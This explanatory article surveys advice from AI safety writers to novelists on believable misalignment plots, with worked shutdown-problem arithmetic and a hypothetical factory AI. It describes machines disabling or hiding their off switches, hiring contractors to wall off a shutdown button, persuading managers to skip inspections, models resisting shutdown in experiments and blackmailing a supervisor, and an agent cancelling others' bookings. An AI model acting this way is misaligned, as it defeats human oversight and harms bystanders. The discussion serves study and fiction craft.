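# Advice from AI safety writers to novelists and screenwriters on plausible AI misalignment plots

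## Who has advised fiction writers about AI, and what did they say?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Since at least 2001, some people who work in the field or write about it have offered advice on how novels and films could show an AI system going wrong in a way that a researcher would find believable. The advice is sparse and scattered across an appendix to a technical monograph, forum posts, the rules of a short-story contest and a guide to brainstorming plots. The advisers disagree on many points, but most recommend replacing the robot army and the machine's hatred of humanity with a capable system that causes harm because doing so helps it achieve its goal.

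### The complaint

In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with humanoid robots. People who believe that AI could cause a real catastrophe have struggled to escape the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an early non-profit in the field, complained about it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, opens with the complaint that outside a few niche circles, people know AI catastrophe only as "Terminator-style dangers" and brush it off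 as silly science fiction.

These complaints differ slightly. The 2025 post is about ridicule, which a better film could perhaps stop, while Yudkowsky worried about how films frame the subject. Viewers of the Terminator films didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the story, yet people answered his questions about very smart machines by asking whether they hadn't led to nuclear war, as though the film recorded real events on another planet. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* thinks about marching armies and which side ought to win, and overlooks the range of minds that somebody might build and how hard it would be to predict one smarter than any human.

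Yudkowsky also doubted that more careful fiction would help. A forecaster can spread belief over many possibilities, but an author cannot write "I don't know" and has to choose one course of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings. As an example of how stories distort the odds, he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said that sudden human extinction may be much likelier than a human victory over robot warriors but wouldn't be much fun to watch. On this view, even a scrupulous film leaves its audience with one vivid case, which they rely on instead of thinking the question through. This is a serious objection to advising novelists at all, and most later advisers gave their advice without answering it.

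### The vocabulary

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, with or without malice. If a city tells a program to keep traffic moving and it does so by shutting ambulances out of the centre, the program is misaligned. *Capability* is what a system can do, as distinct from what it is trying to do. Films are often inconsistent about capability, with characters describing a machine as enormously intelligent before a few people with rifles defeat it in the last act.

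*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually refers to a nearer milestone, a machine that roughly matches people across mental tasks. A *language model* is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, then train it further to act as an assistant. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, for example by using a computer, rather than only answering questions. The oldest advice to writers predates this kind of language model, and its age is noticeable in places.

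### Clichés, jokes and clever characters: 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky (2001) wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length account of how one might design an AI with benevolent goals, to get comments from academics and futurists, not to advise novelists. Partway through, he spends a page on film clichés about AI. He says that in films, all AIs behave like emotionally repressed humans. An evil AI feels the need to make self-justifying speeches, and a good AI that turns evil instantly acquires every negative human emotion. Film AIs also think at human speed except on stereotypically intellectual tasks, so the audience can watch a machine's "Awful Realization" unfold on its face, whereas a real AI's realization might take microseconds or a century.

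His reason was that humans evolved to resent low status, because over millions of years of tribal politics status decided who got food and mates. A program has no such ancestry, so an author who gives it a grudge has borrowed a human trait. He considered two clichés fairly realistic: the newborn AI that takes over the global computer network in five minutes, and the ship's computer that can beat any of the crew at chess. In another entry, he mocked films for assuming that every AI, however primitive, understands ordinary speech. The screenwriters guessed better than he did on that point, since language models became fluent in English while they were still poor at many other things.

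The appendix has a reading list and a viewing list. For plot elements, Yudkowsky recommends, among others, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, especially its first seven pages; Greg Egan's *Quarantine*, for its fair treatment of coercive mind control; and Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay*, for the heartwarming parts about a golem. The viewing list is labeled as covering accurate and inaccurate depictions, but it includes only *The Matrix* and the first two Terminator films, and he doesn't describe any of them as simply accurate. He calls *The Matrix* "an excellent movie" but says its AIs are not cognitively realistic. Early in the monograph he names Skynet as a typical "Evil Hollywood AI", but in the appendix he decides that the enemy machines in the Terminator films don't have enough personality to qualify.

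Yudkowsky's most useful remark for a screenwriter is about the friendly robot in *Terminator 2*, which gradually takes on human ways. In the cinema version, it does so just by spending time with humans. In a scene cut from the film, the boy John Connor takes out the robot's chip, flips a switch that allows it to learn, and tells it to acquire human behaviours. Yudkowsky thought the longer version explained events much better but the shorter one was the better movie. So the earliest of these advisers had already found a case where the more plausible version was weaker as drama.

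Eleven years later, Stuart Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012) made the same complaint as a joke. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offered ten tips to an AI bent on destroying humanity. The first and last are both "Humanoid robots? Really?" He advised the AI to avoid any attack that would make a good film, and to prefer the sort of film in which everyone is dead before the opening credits end. He also advised it to play nice and become indispensable before making any aggressive move, and not to leave disaffected humans with technical skills alive to cause trouble.

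Armstrong's readers were LessWrong regulars who already understood the joke, though a screenwriter could invert the items on the list and use them as corrections. One of those readers proposed a genre of cautionary tales in which a villain keeps building AIs to destroy the world and keeps failing because he makes the usual mistakes about AI. In a sample scene, the villain orders an AI to take control of his losing robots and save them from destruction, and the AI makes them surrender.

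Yudkowsky did later write for authors. In December 2014 the LessWrong user katydee (2014), in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, pointed readers to a series of Tumblr posts he had just finished. By then he had a following among fiction readers, thanks to his long fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The guide concerns clever characters of any kind, so its bearing on AI is indirect. The lone comment under the announcement passes on a reaction from Wildbow, the pen name of a popular author of web serials. Shown the guide, Wildbow apparently replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural." (A similar-sounding piece, *Singularity Writing Advice*, belongs with guides to explanatory prose; *Rhetoric for the Good* (2011) lists it alongside *A Field Guide for Science Writers*, and it can be left aside.)

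### Writers ask for help: 2020 to 2023

In the 2020s, the questions began to come from people who wrote fiction themselves. In *When can Fiction Change the World?* (2020), a novelist told LessWrong readers that he wanted to spend part of his professional time on novels about AI. Unlike most people in these threads, he earned his living by writing, and had lived for five years on self-published variations on *Pride and Prejudice*. Examples of what GPT-3, then a new language model, could do had made him more worried, and he wanted his books to improve the wider conversation about AI.

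Bard (2023), a fiction writer posting under a username, also began *AI Fables* with a question: which ideas about AI could a story usefully convey? He had a list of messages to spread, drawn up by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, such as that alignment research is good for society. He didn't want to use it because he was "allergic to propaganda", and preferred smaller, nuts-and-bolts ideas from which readers could draw their own conclusions. Of all the advisers, Bard comes closest to answering Yudkowsky's objection about fictional evidence. A fable that shows how a mechanism works is not a forecast, so it matters less that the author had to choose one course of events out of many.

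Bard's list is the closest thing the field has to a syllabus for authors, but most of its terms need explaining. Neural networks, the structures inside modern AI systems, are black boxes, meaning that even their builders cannot just look inside to see why they produce a given answer. AI systems are unlikely to think like people. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal, which researchers call orthogonality. Systems with quite different goals may still take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining money or staying switched on, which researchers call instrumental convergence. In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If it can improve itself, it may gain that strength quickly. Bard added that a world with one dominant AI poses different problems from a world with many, that arms races can lead to outcomes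 nobody wants, and that AI systems might deserve rights, though granting rights by mistake could make a dangerous system harder to control.

Bard also noted that stories of djinn and golems already illustrate *outer misalignment*, in which a system follows its instructions exactly but the instructions were wrong. He wanted an equally good fable for *inner misalignment*, in which the designers choose a sound objective but the system learns a different goal in training.

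A commenter who had once written such genie stories replied that they had become a trap, because they assume that someone can give a superintelligence an order it will keep following. The commenter argued that with deep learning (training large neural networks), no one knows how to instil a preference that lasts as the system grows smarter, so the plot would never get as far as a badly worded wish. Another commenter disagreed, saying that engineers may yet learn to give such orders and that the stories teach people to choose their wishes carefully. If the first commenter is right, the genre's most familiar plot is out of date, and an author would have to start with a machine that never acquired the intended goal.

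Bard had worked out his ideas with Damon Sasi, another fiction writer. Sasi (2023) posted the brief for a contest, *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!*, on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long paid attention to AI risk. He offered $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for stories of up to about 6,000 words, and some entrants could also win an invitation to a writing retreat in Oxford. The brief repeats Bard's list and adds a heading on characters who take the danger seriously without sinking into dread. Sasi praised the television series *Black Mirror* as a source of modern fables, but he wanted stories that don't moralise at readers. The most concrete craft advice came from a commenter, who told writers to avoid the term "utility maximizer" and instead build a situation that makes it obvious what one is.

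Sasi reported in *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* that the contest received between 33 and 40 entries, depending on how they are counted. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, won with "The King and the Golem", about how hard it is to justify trust in a person or a tool. Alexander Wales came second with a story in which people defer to a machine's better judgement and small inconsistencies add up to disaster. A writer posting as dr_s came third with two reworkings of traditional tales. As Sasi describes them, none of the winning stories depends on a machine that hates anyone. The retreat produced about 21 more stories and scripts.

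### A brainstorming guide and a plea for a blockbuster: 2024 and 2025

Bard and Sasi told writers what to convey and left them to find the plot. *Brainstorming AI Safety Fiction*, by Alyssia Jovellanos, starts with the plot. Jovellanos is an engineer, formerly at Google and Microsoft, who does evaluation work for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. Her guide is the opening session of a curriculum for beginners. She had taken a writing course in December 2024 with BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety.

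Jovellanos's method is to find a situation that moves you, such as a therapist realising that one of her patients is an AI, and then ask "What if?" repeatedly, because the interesting ideas tend to come after thirty to fifty questions. In her example, an AI is trying to learn human values. What if it learns from a single, biased person? What if it notices that people act against the values they profess, and starts trying to "fix" them? A writer can then move the premise into another field. For example, an AI creativity coach told to optimise human potential might induce creative blocks in its clients to force a breakthrough. She also turns ten themes from safety research into questions about failure, then reframes each question as a hopeful one.

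Of all this advice, Jovellanos's is the most helpful for getting a beginner from a concept to a plot, but it helps less with plausibility. She reminds writers to keep the core safety concerns in mind, but gives no other way to tell which of the fifty questions describes something that could happen. Her first suggested starting point, an AI that takes its instructions too literally, is the genie plot that Bard's commenter wanted to retire.

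Jovellanos is also kinder to old films than most of the other advisers. In her course project, she says HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, demonstrates a failure of inner alignment. She also finds an early case of specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, in *Star Trek*. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?*, a page on the AI safety question-and-answer site AISafety.info, similarly groups *2001* and *Ex Machina* with stories about AIs that have harmless-looking assignments but still come into conflict with their makers.

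The blockbuster post rejects all of this: "Forget Terminator or HAL entirely." Jovellanos has the better case, at least on HAL, because HAL kills astronauts to protect its mission and not out of malice, which is roughly the kind of motive the advisers recommend.

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* was written for people with money, by someone who admits to being neither a director nor a screenwriter. It proposes a film modelled on *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, and suggests a plot that starts with the flawed chatbots of mid-2025 and ends the world in the last few minutes. The film is meant to frighten the public into demanding legislation, which is close to what Bard had called propaganda. One reader, going by hearsay, put all spending on alignment at about $150 million and wondered whether anybody in the field could pay for such a film. Another replied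 that Hollywood was the obvious source of funds, and urged people to write treatments and talk to anyone they knew in film or television.

### Professionals and enthusiasts

Very little of this advice was meant for professional fiction writers. Yudkowsky wrote for researchers and futurists in 2001, Armstrong wrote to amuse his fellow forum members, and Jovellanos taught beginners. Anyone could submit a story to Sasi, whether or not they had been published, but he advertised on a forum for effective altruists. The 2014 guide to characters was for any fiction writer and was not specifically about AI.

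People in the contest thread worried that few people would read the stories. One feared they would never be read outside the movement's own blogs. A prizewinner from two earlier contests agreed that even winning entries rarely circulate widely. Another reader guessed that a few hundred people would watch a video he recommended on Twitter, but fewer than ten would read a short story. He suggested treating the entries as pitches for the screen. Sasi similarly hoped for an anthology and perhaps animations and audiobooks.

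The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has sponsored several initiatives that bring fiction writers and technologists together, according to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. The institute's Emilia Javorsky told the magazine that people cannot mitigate risks they cannot imagine.

Screenwriters also get advice on AI villains from within their own trade. No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* warns that such villains tend to look recycled or ridiculous, and that audiences will struggle to fear something that helps them draft a résumé. The film-making site has no stake in AI safety, and its article focuses on what still works on viewers, with little attention to accuracy, but its complaint is much like the one about *The Terminator*.

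Only a few instructions come from more than one of the AI safety advisers:

| Instruction | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| Do not give the machine human emotions or a human way of thinking | Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Bard, Sasi |
| Let the harm come from a flawed goal or instruction | Bard, Sasi, Jovellanos |
| Let the machine hide its strength or its plans | Armstrong, Bard, Sasi, Jovellanos |
| Drop the Terminator and its humanoid robots | Armstrong, *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* |
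| Do not preach | Bard, Sasi |
| Build the story on a person or situation that moves the reader | Sasi, Jovellanos |

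## What should the machine want, if it is not evil?

If a writer takes away a machine's hatred, the machine needs another motive, or the harm in the story has no cause. The advisers suggest a goal, often a dull one such as filling an order, that the machine can reach more easily by pushing people aside. A goal needs much less backstory than hatred, because people give machines goals all the time and hardly anyone would build hatred into one on purpose.

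### From a goal to a conflict

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017), then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained about journalists who expect a clever machine to develop a human hunger for power, or to find its orders foolish and rebel. Instead of the Terminator, he showed his audience Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then cannot make it stop. Soares asked them to imagine that Mickey had written the broom's program. The program has no capacity for resentment. It has a score that depends only on whether the cauldron is full, and it predicts how each available action would affect that score and picks one with a high predicted score.

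The program still goes wrong, for two reasons. Its score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't account for them. The program also maximises the *expected* score, which means it weighs each outcome by its probability. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected score slightly by fetching another bucket in case there is a leak, so a job that sounds small has no natural end.

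Getting from there to a conflict with people takes two more steps. The first is instrumental convergence, from Bard's list, which says that money, access and staying switched on are instrumental goals for almost any system. The second is that people own most of the resources and control the switches, so a machine that goes after either will probably come into conflict with somebody, whatever its makers built it to do. Soares thought Mickey's failure to stop the broom was realistic too, at least for a system that is good at predicting its surroundings. Such a system might copy itself to the internet, or trick its programmers into thinking it was safer than it was.

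### The switch, in numbers

Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of finishing its task if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 0.2 chance that somebody switches it off first. It has a 0.8 chance of staying on, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch before it starts raises that chance to 0.9. The system's entire motive for disabling the switch is this gain of 18 percentage points, not fear of death or any opinion about the person holding the switch.

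The sum moves a system to act only under certain conditions. The system must choose its actions by their predicted effect on the task, as Mickey's program does and many AI systems do not. It must know about the switch and have some way to reach it. Tampering must cost less than it gains, and nothing besides the finished task can count for much. Changing these conditions changes the answer:

| What changes | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch |
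|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| People notice tampering 30% of the time, and then shut the system down for good | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| The designers deduct 0.25 for tampering | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Shutdown earns 0.90, the same as carrying on | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Tampering no longer benefits the system once the chance of discovery exceeds 20% or the penalty exceeds 0.18. The penalty seems the easiest repair, though it requires the designers to define tampering. A definition that covers only physical interference would miss a system that talks its operator out of pressing the switch.

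The last row makes the system indifferent to the switch. Soares pointed out that such a system behaves, mathematically, as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't interfere with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button as dead code, or build helper programs that ignore it. If the designers make shutdown worth more than work, the system has a reason to get itself switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and one that expects to do better with it pressed will press it. One assumption is that the agent has no preference against tampering as such. The reasoning supports an unusual plot, in which a machine goads its crew into shutting it down, just as well as the usual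 one, in which it resists.

Another remedy is to leave the machine unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, only the good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better with a working switch because a human pressing it is evidence that the plan is bad.

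This holds only if the human is a decent judge. In the same example, if the human decides wrongly four times in ten, the value of waiting falls to 2, and if the human errs more often than that, the robot does better to go ahead without asking. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by consulting anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The dangerous machine in these models is the confident one, so a novelist could write about a machine that has watched its owners make mistakes and is sure it knows what they need.

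Language models don't have a simple scoring function like the broom's. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training, which might make it reluctant to interfere with its off switch, or might reward finished tasks so strongly that it overcomes this reluctance. Thorstad accepts that some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and that one blackmailed a fictional supervisor, but he thinks this is far from showing that a system would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. He also argues that the technical fixes carry a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. That gives a fictional company an ordinary commercial reason to leave them out.

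### The objection that machines never evolved

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer then at Facebook, reject the idea that intelligent machines will want to dominate people. They argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", and that people connect the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are also intelligent, but they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

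Most of the advisers would agree with nearly all of this. Yudkowsky made the same point about evolution in 2001, and Soares told his audience at Google that a system's goals and its abilities are independent. All of them would cut the same lines from a bad script. But Zador and LeCun conclude that an accidental takeover is very unlikely, while the others think an ordinary goal is enough to cause one.

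LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Russell replied by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is even a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. He pointed out that the robot has no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct.

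LeCun replied that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to resist. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards, and they could add new safeguards whenever a problem appeared. If all that failed, he argued, a second machine designed only to stop the first would beat it. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody sells such cars. Zador asked who had decided that disabling the human was the best plan, given that other humans might retaliate. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

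Russell is right about his own model, but "however small" holds only because the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. In the earlier example, if the chance of shutdown is 1% instead of 20%, disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 89.1% to 90%, and a 2% risk of discovery would outweigh that gain. Zador's point about retaliation therefore seriously limits the argument. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is weaker, because a robot that maximises its probability of success, like Soares's broom, may stay on guard in case it delivered the wrong cup.

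Russell's best evidence on stupidity came from LeCun, who had mentioned that Facebook no longer maximised clicks. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, which it had given to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable because people had noticed the side effects and fixed them. A story built on this argument needs intelligent people who choose a bad objective for an understandable reason, and some reason why the correction comes too late.

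Two other arguments against the worry have not held up well. Zador and LeCun cite Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human, as evidence that people can choose a machine's goals. But Asimov's stories are largely about the laws failing. AISafety.info gives the example of "Liar!", in which a robot can hurt someone by telling the truth or by hiding it, and the law doesn't help it choose. LeCun also told Russell that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. But in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier describe agents that now browse the web, deploy code and move money over many steps without checking with anyone.

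Russell's reply shows that a machine can have a motive for harm without any feelings about people, but not how often machines will have one. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about power-seeking, reviewed the exchange as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He thought it might confuse newcomers because nobody in it was arguing about the right question. He thought they should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system would learn to do it, given a realistic environment and some view of what goals an AI might have.

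Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a companion to his shutdown paper, questions whether an agent will pursue power just because power is useful to it. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An artificial agent may likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Even an agent that does seek power might seek only a little. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is, strictly speaking, misaligned, but it is unlikely to try to overthrow anyone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power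 without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

These gaps matter less to a novelist than to a forecaster, because the novelist needs only one believable machine and can leave open how common such machines would be. But the novelist still has to show the conditions that make the motive plausible, including a goal that outweighs the machine's other concerns and a good chance of getting away with it.

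### What wish stories teach, and where they mislead

The machine's goal also has to differ from what people wanted, and the oldest models for that are stories about wishes. Besides the djinn and golems that Bard mentioned, AISafety.info lists King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Raghavan and Schneier read Midas as a story about language as well as greed. The gods didn't cheat him, and he could never have listed in advance everything he didn't want turned to gold.

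*AI Alignment*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, adds W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* to the list, but the story is a poor model for a screenwriter. In it, a holy man puts a spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. Because the spell is meant to cause harm, a writer who copies it ends up with a malicious machine again.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a wish story in which the wish-granter has no mind. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, you are in a wheelchair, and you have a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome you specify more likely. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you ask it to increase your mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and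 breaks her neck. You can keep adding exceptions, but the wish left out almost everything you value about your mother, so there is always another way for it to go wrong. The pump is clearly not a villain, which makes the story a useful exercise for writers who keep making their machines evil.

A wish can go wrong because the wisher doesn't know precisely what she wants, though wish stories often leave the impression that better wording would have saved everyone. A reader of *AI Fables* posted an extract from the serial novel *Soul Bound* that shows both problems. A singer asks a powerful, sarcastic genie for a tasty sausage. Her attempts kill various people, and at one point the whole population of the world, before she finds a request that works: she tells the genie to read her mind and do what she would approve of if she understood the effects. She then meets a friendlier and much stronger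 genie, who will grant one wish for the whole future of humanity and never depart from it. She wishes for nice, meaningful lives full of fun, and the genie fills the universe with orchestras, wiping out alien species along the way. By the end of the scene, the main problem is that she doesn't know precisely what she wants and won't get a second try, more than how she phrases the wish.

The old stories also suggest that the machine fails because it takes people too literally. Language models usually grasp what people mean. Thorstad tested GPT-4o with a scenario of Russell's in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When asked whether it would do the same, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it understood the request, but much weaker evidence of what an agent with a laboratory would do. In 2024, Yudkowsky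 added a note to his parable saying that people had misread it as a claim about what a superintelligence could understand, when he had meant it to be about what one would *want*. AISafety.info treats the dispute as open.

Raghavan and Schneier have a distinction that helps here. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), where they propose a way to measure how far AI agents stray from what their users meant, they separate "Dionysus" genies from "golem" genies. A Dionysus genie misreads the request. Asked to deal with your spam calls, it changes your phone number. A golem genie gets the request right and tramples whatever is in the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds everyone else out of the queue. They report a real case of this sort, in which an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. The golem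 genie is the better choice for a story about a capable machine, because it can understand the request perfectly well. (The name is a little unfair to golems. Someone on a forum who looked for a version of the legend in which the golem follows orders beyond their intended meaning couldn't find one, and another reader put his own belief in it down to Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay*.)

### The factory that wanted to be left alone

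A forum commenter once pitched a film that illustrates most of this reasoning. He based it on a half-remembered science fiction novel about a team sent to inspect a fully automated factory, which treats the inspectors as a threat to its work and attacks them. He thought this would make a good film, with robots to fight in mysterious places and a machine that defends itself without having turned evil. The factory has an off button. Its programmers told it to shut down if anyone pressed the button, but forgot to tell it to let people reach the button.

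That precisely describes a known design problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three requirements for a machine that people can safely turn off. It must stop when somebody uses the shutdown mechanism, it must not try to block or force its use, and it must otherwise do its job well. The factory meets the first and third requirements but fails the second. It guards the button because it would shut down if somebody pressed it, which an audience can understand without any theory.

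The weak point is where the goal came from. Programmers who just forgot a command would be the stupid people LeCun said would not exist, so the omission needs a reason that would have seemed sensible at the time. Perhaps anyone could reach the button in an early version, and the owners lost a week's output whenever a cleaner leaned on it. They might then have told the factory to protect production from accidental stoppages, which is close to what they wanted and differs only when someone intends to stop the line.

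The commenter also couldn't remember why the inspectors came, which matters more than he seems to have thought. If the visit is routine, the factory's best plan is to pass the inspection, because an attack would bring more people with better weapons. If the inspectors have come to close an obsolete plant, fighting can be the better plan even when the factory will probably lose, so a screenwriter can write a desperate battle without making the factory feel desperate. Suppose the inspectors have a 95% chance of shutting the factory down if it cooperates, and it has a 90% chance of finishing its order if it stays open. Cooperating then gives it a 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% chance of finishing, while a fight it would win only one time in ten gives it a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance.

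Audiences have seen self-preservation many times, so a plot can open with something else. Tarsney's point about power suggests that an author should settle the machine's final goal first, then work out what it would collect to reach that goal. A trading program would want money. The factory would want spare parts, electricity and perhaps control of the road its deliveries use. The first odd thing the inspectors find could be a warehouse with forty years' supply of conveyor belts, which they may well see as good planning.

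In the pitch, one of the inspectors explains the factory's motive to the rest of the team, which is better than having the machine explain itself but is still a speech. The factory's behaviour could show the motive instead. Its robots might chase anyone who walks towards the button and ignore anyone who walks away, or break off in the middle of a fight to clear a jam on the line. Motive is harder to show in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), because the danger lies in a conversation between two computers. A commenter on AISafety.info's LessWrong article notes that the two machines talk so fast, and in concepts so difficult, that their creators can't see the conspiracy forming. This hides the plan well, but it also hides the motive, and the film ends up having Colossus announce its intentions in a broadcast.

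The factory film could take its last scene from LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee. The final crate leaves the loading bay, the robots stop where they stand, and the door to the button unlocks. The survivors see that the factory only wanted to stay on to fill the order. A writer who wants a darker ending could follow Soares instead and have the factory start recounting the crates to make sure the order is complete.

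## How can the machine act without a robot body, and how clever should it be?

Armstrong would probably have cut the factory's robots from the script first. His list only jokes about them, but there is a serious case against them. A humanoid robot is a slow and conspicuous way for software to get something done. Somebody has to build it, it can only be in one place at a time, and soldiers can shoot it. A program with an email account and a budget can often get the same job done by asking people to do it.

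Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, mentions in passing a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly. It can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. But if it could get onto the internet, it could message a nearby bystander and offer them twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face, so it would not need a body of its own.

### Hands for hire

Suppose the AI running the factory in the film has no robots that can fight. Its owners have given it a purchasing account, an email address and the authority to book contractors, because it would be no use to them if it needed permission for every small purchase. The off button is in a corridor near the loading bay. The AI books a builder to put a partition across the corridor and mentions dust control in the work order. The builder does the job and is paid on time. When the inspectors arrive, the button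 is behind plasterboard, and none of the people involved has knowingly done anything wrong.

The machine can act mostly by spending money and sending messages. Suppliers rarely ask who typed an order, and a polite email moving the inspection to next month might help the factory more than the wall does. Persuasion takes longer. A program that has been right about maintenance for two years can probably talk a regional manager out of sending someone to check, and it may not even have to lie. Other software, such as the door locks and the delivery bookings, will follow its instructions without persuasion. All this looks normal because people have given the machine the authority to do it. The owners gave the factory the password to the purchasing system on the first day to save themselves paperwork, so it doesn't have to break in.

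A writer no longer has to invent much of how a machine could act without a body. By late 2026, an ordinary subscriber could connect an agent to email and payment accounts and let it browse, write to people and buy things. In Raghavan and Schneier's account, an agent running an errand for one person cancelled strangers' gym bookings. The writer still has to deal with checks, such as a bank that queries a large transfer, a supplier who rings back, or an employee who is supposed to read the log but has stopped doing it.

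Hired people also help the plot because they are witnesses. The inspectors can find the builder and ask who sent him, which they couldn't do with a robot. Hired people may also gossip, fall ill or refuse, so a machine that works through them is never fully in control.

A body still makes sense in some stories. Armstrong was mocking humanoid robots, and a forklift or a surgical arm is more plausible if somebody bought it for an ordinary job and the audience has watched it do that job. Bodies also make sense where there is nobody to hire, as on a ship between planets. HAL, which has no humanoid body, kills one astronaut with a work pod and others by switching off their life support.

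The advice against robot bodies is also incomplete. A machine that acts through people needs them alive and working to run the power stations and replace failed chips. A script that ends in human extinction therefore needs robots, or some other means of upkeep, by the last act.

### Vinge's rejected story

A machine without a robot body has to rely on its intelligence, so the author has to think of its clever plans. Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty early in his career, when he tried to follow "Bookworm, Run!" with a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, quotes Vinge's account. The editor John W. Campbell sent him a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

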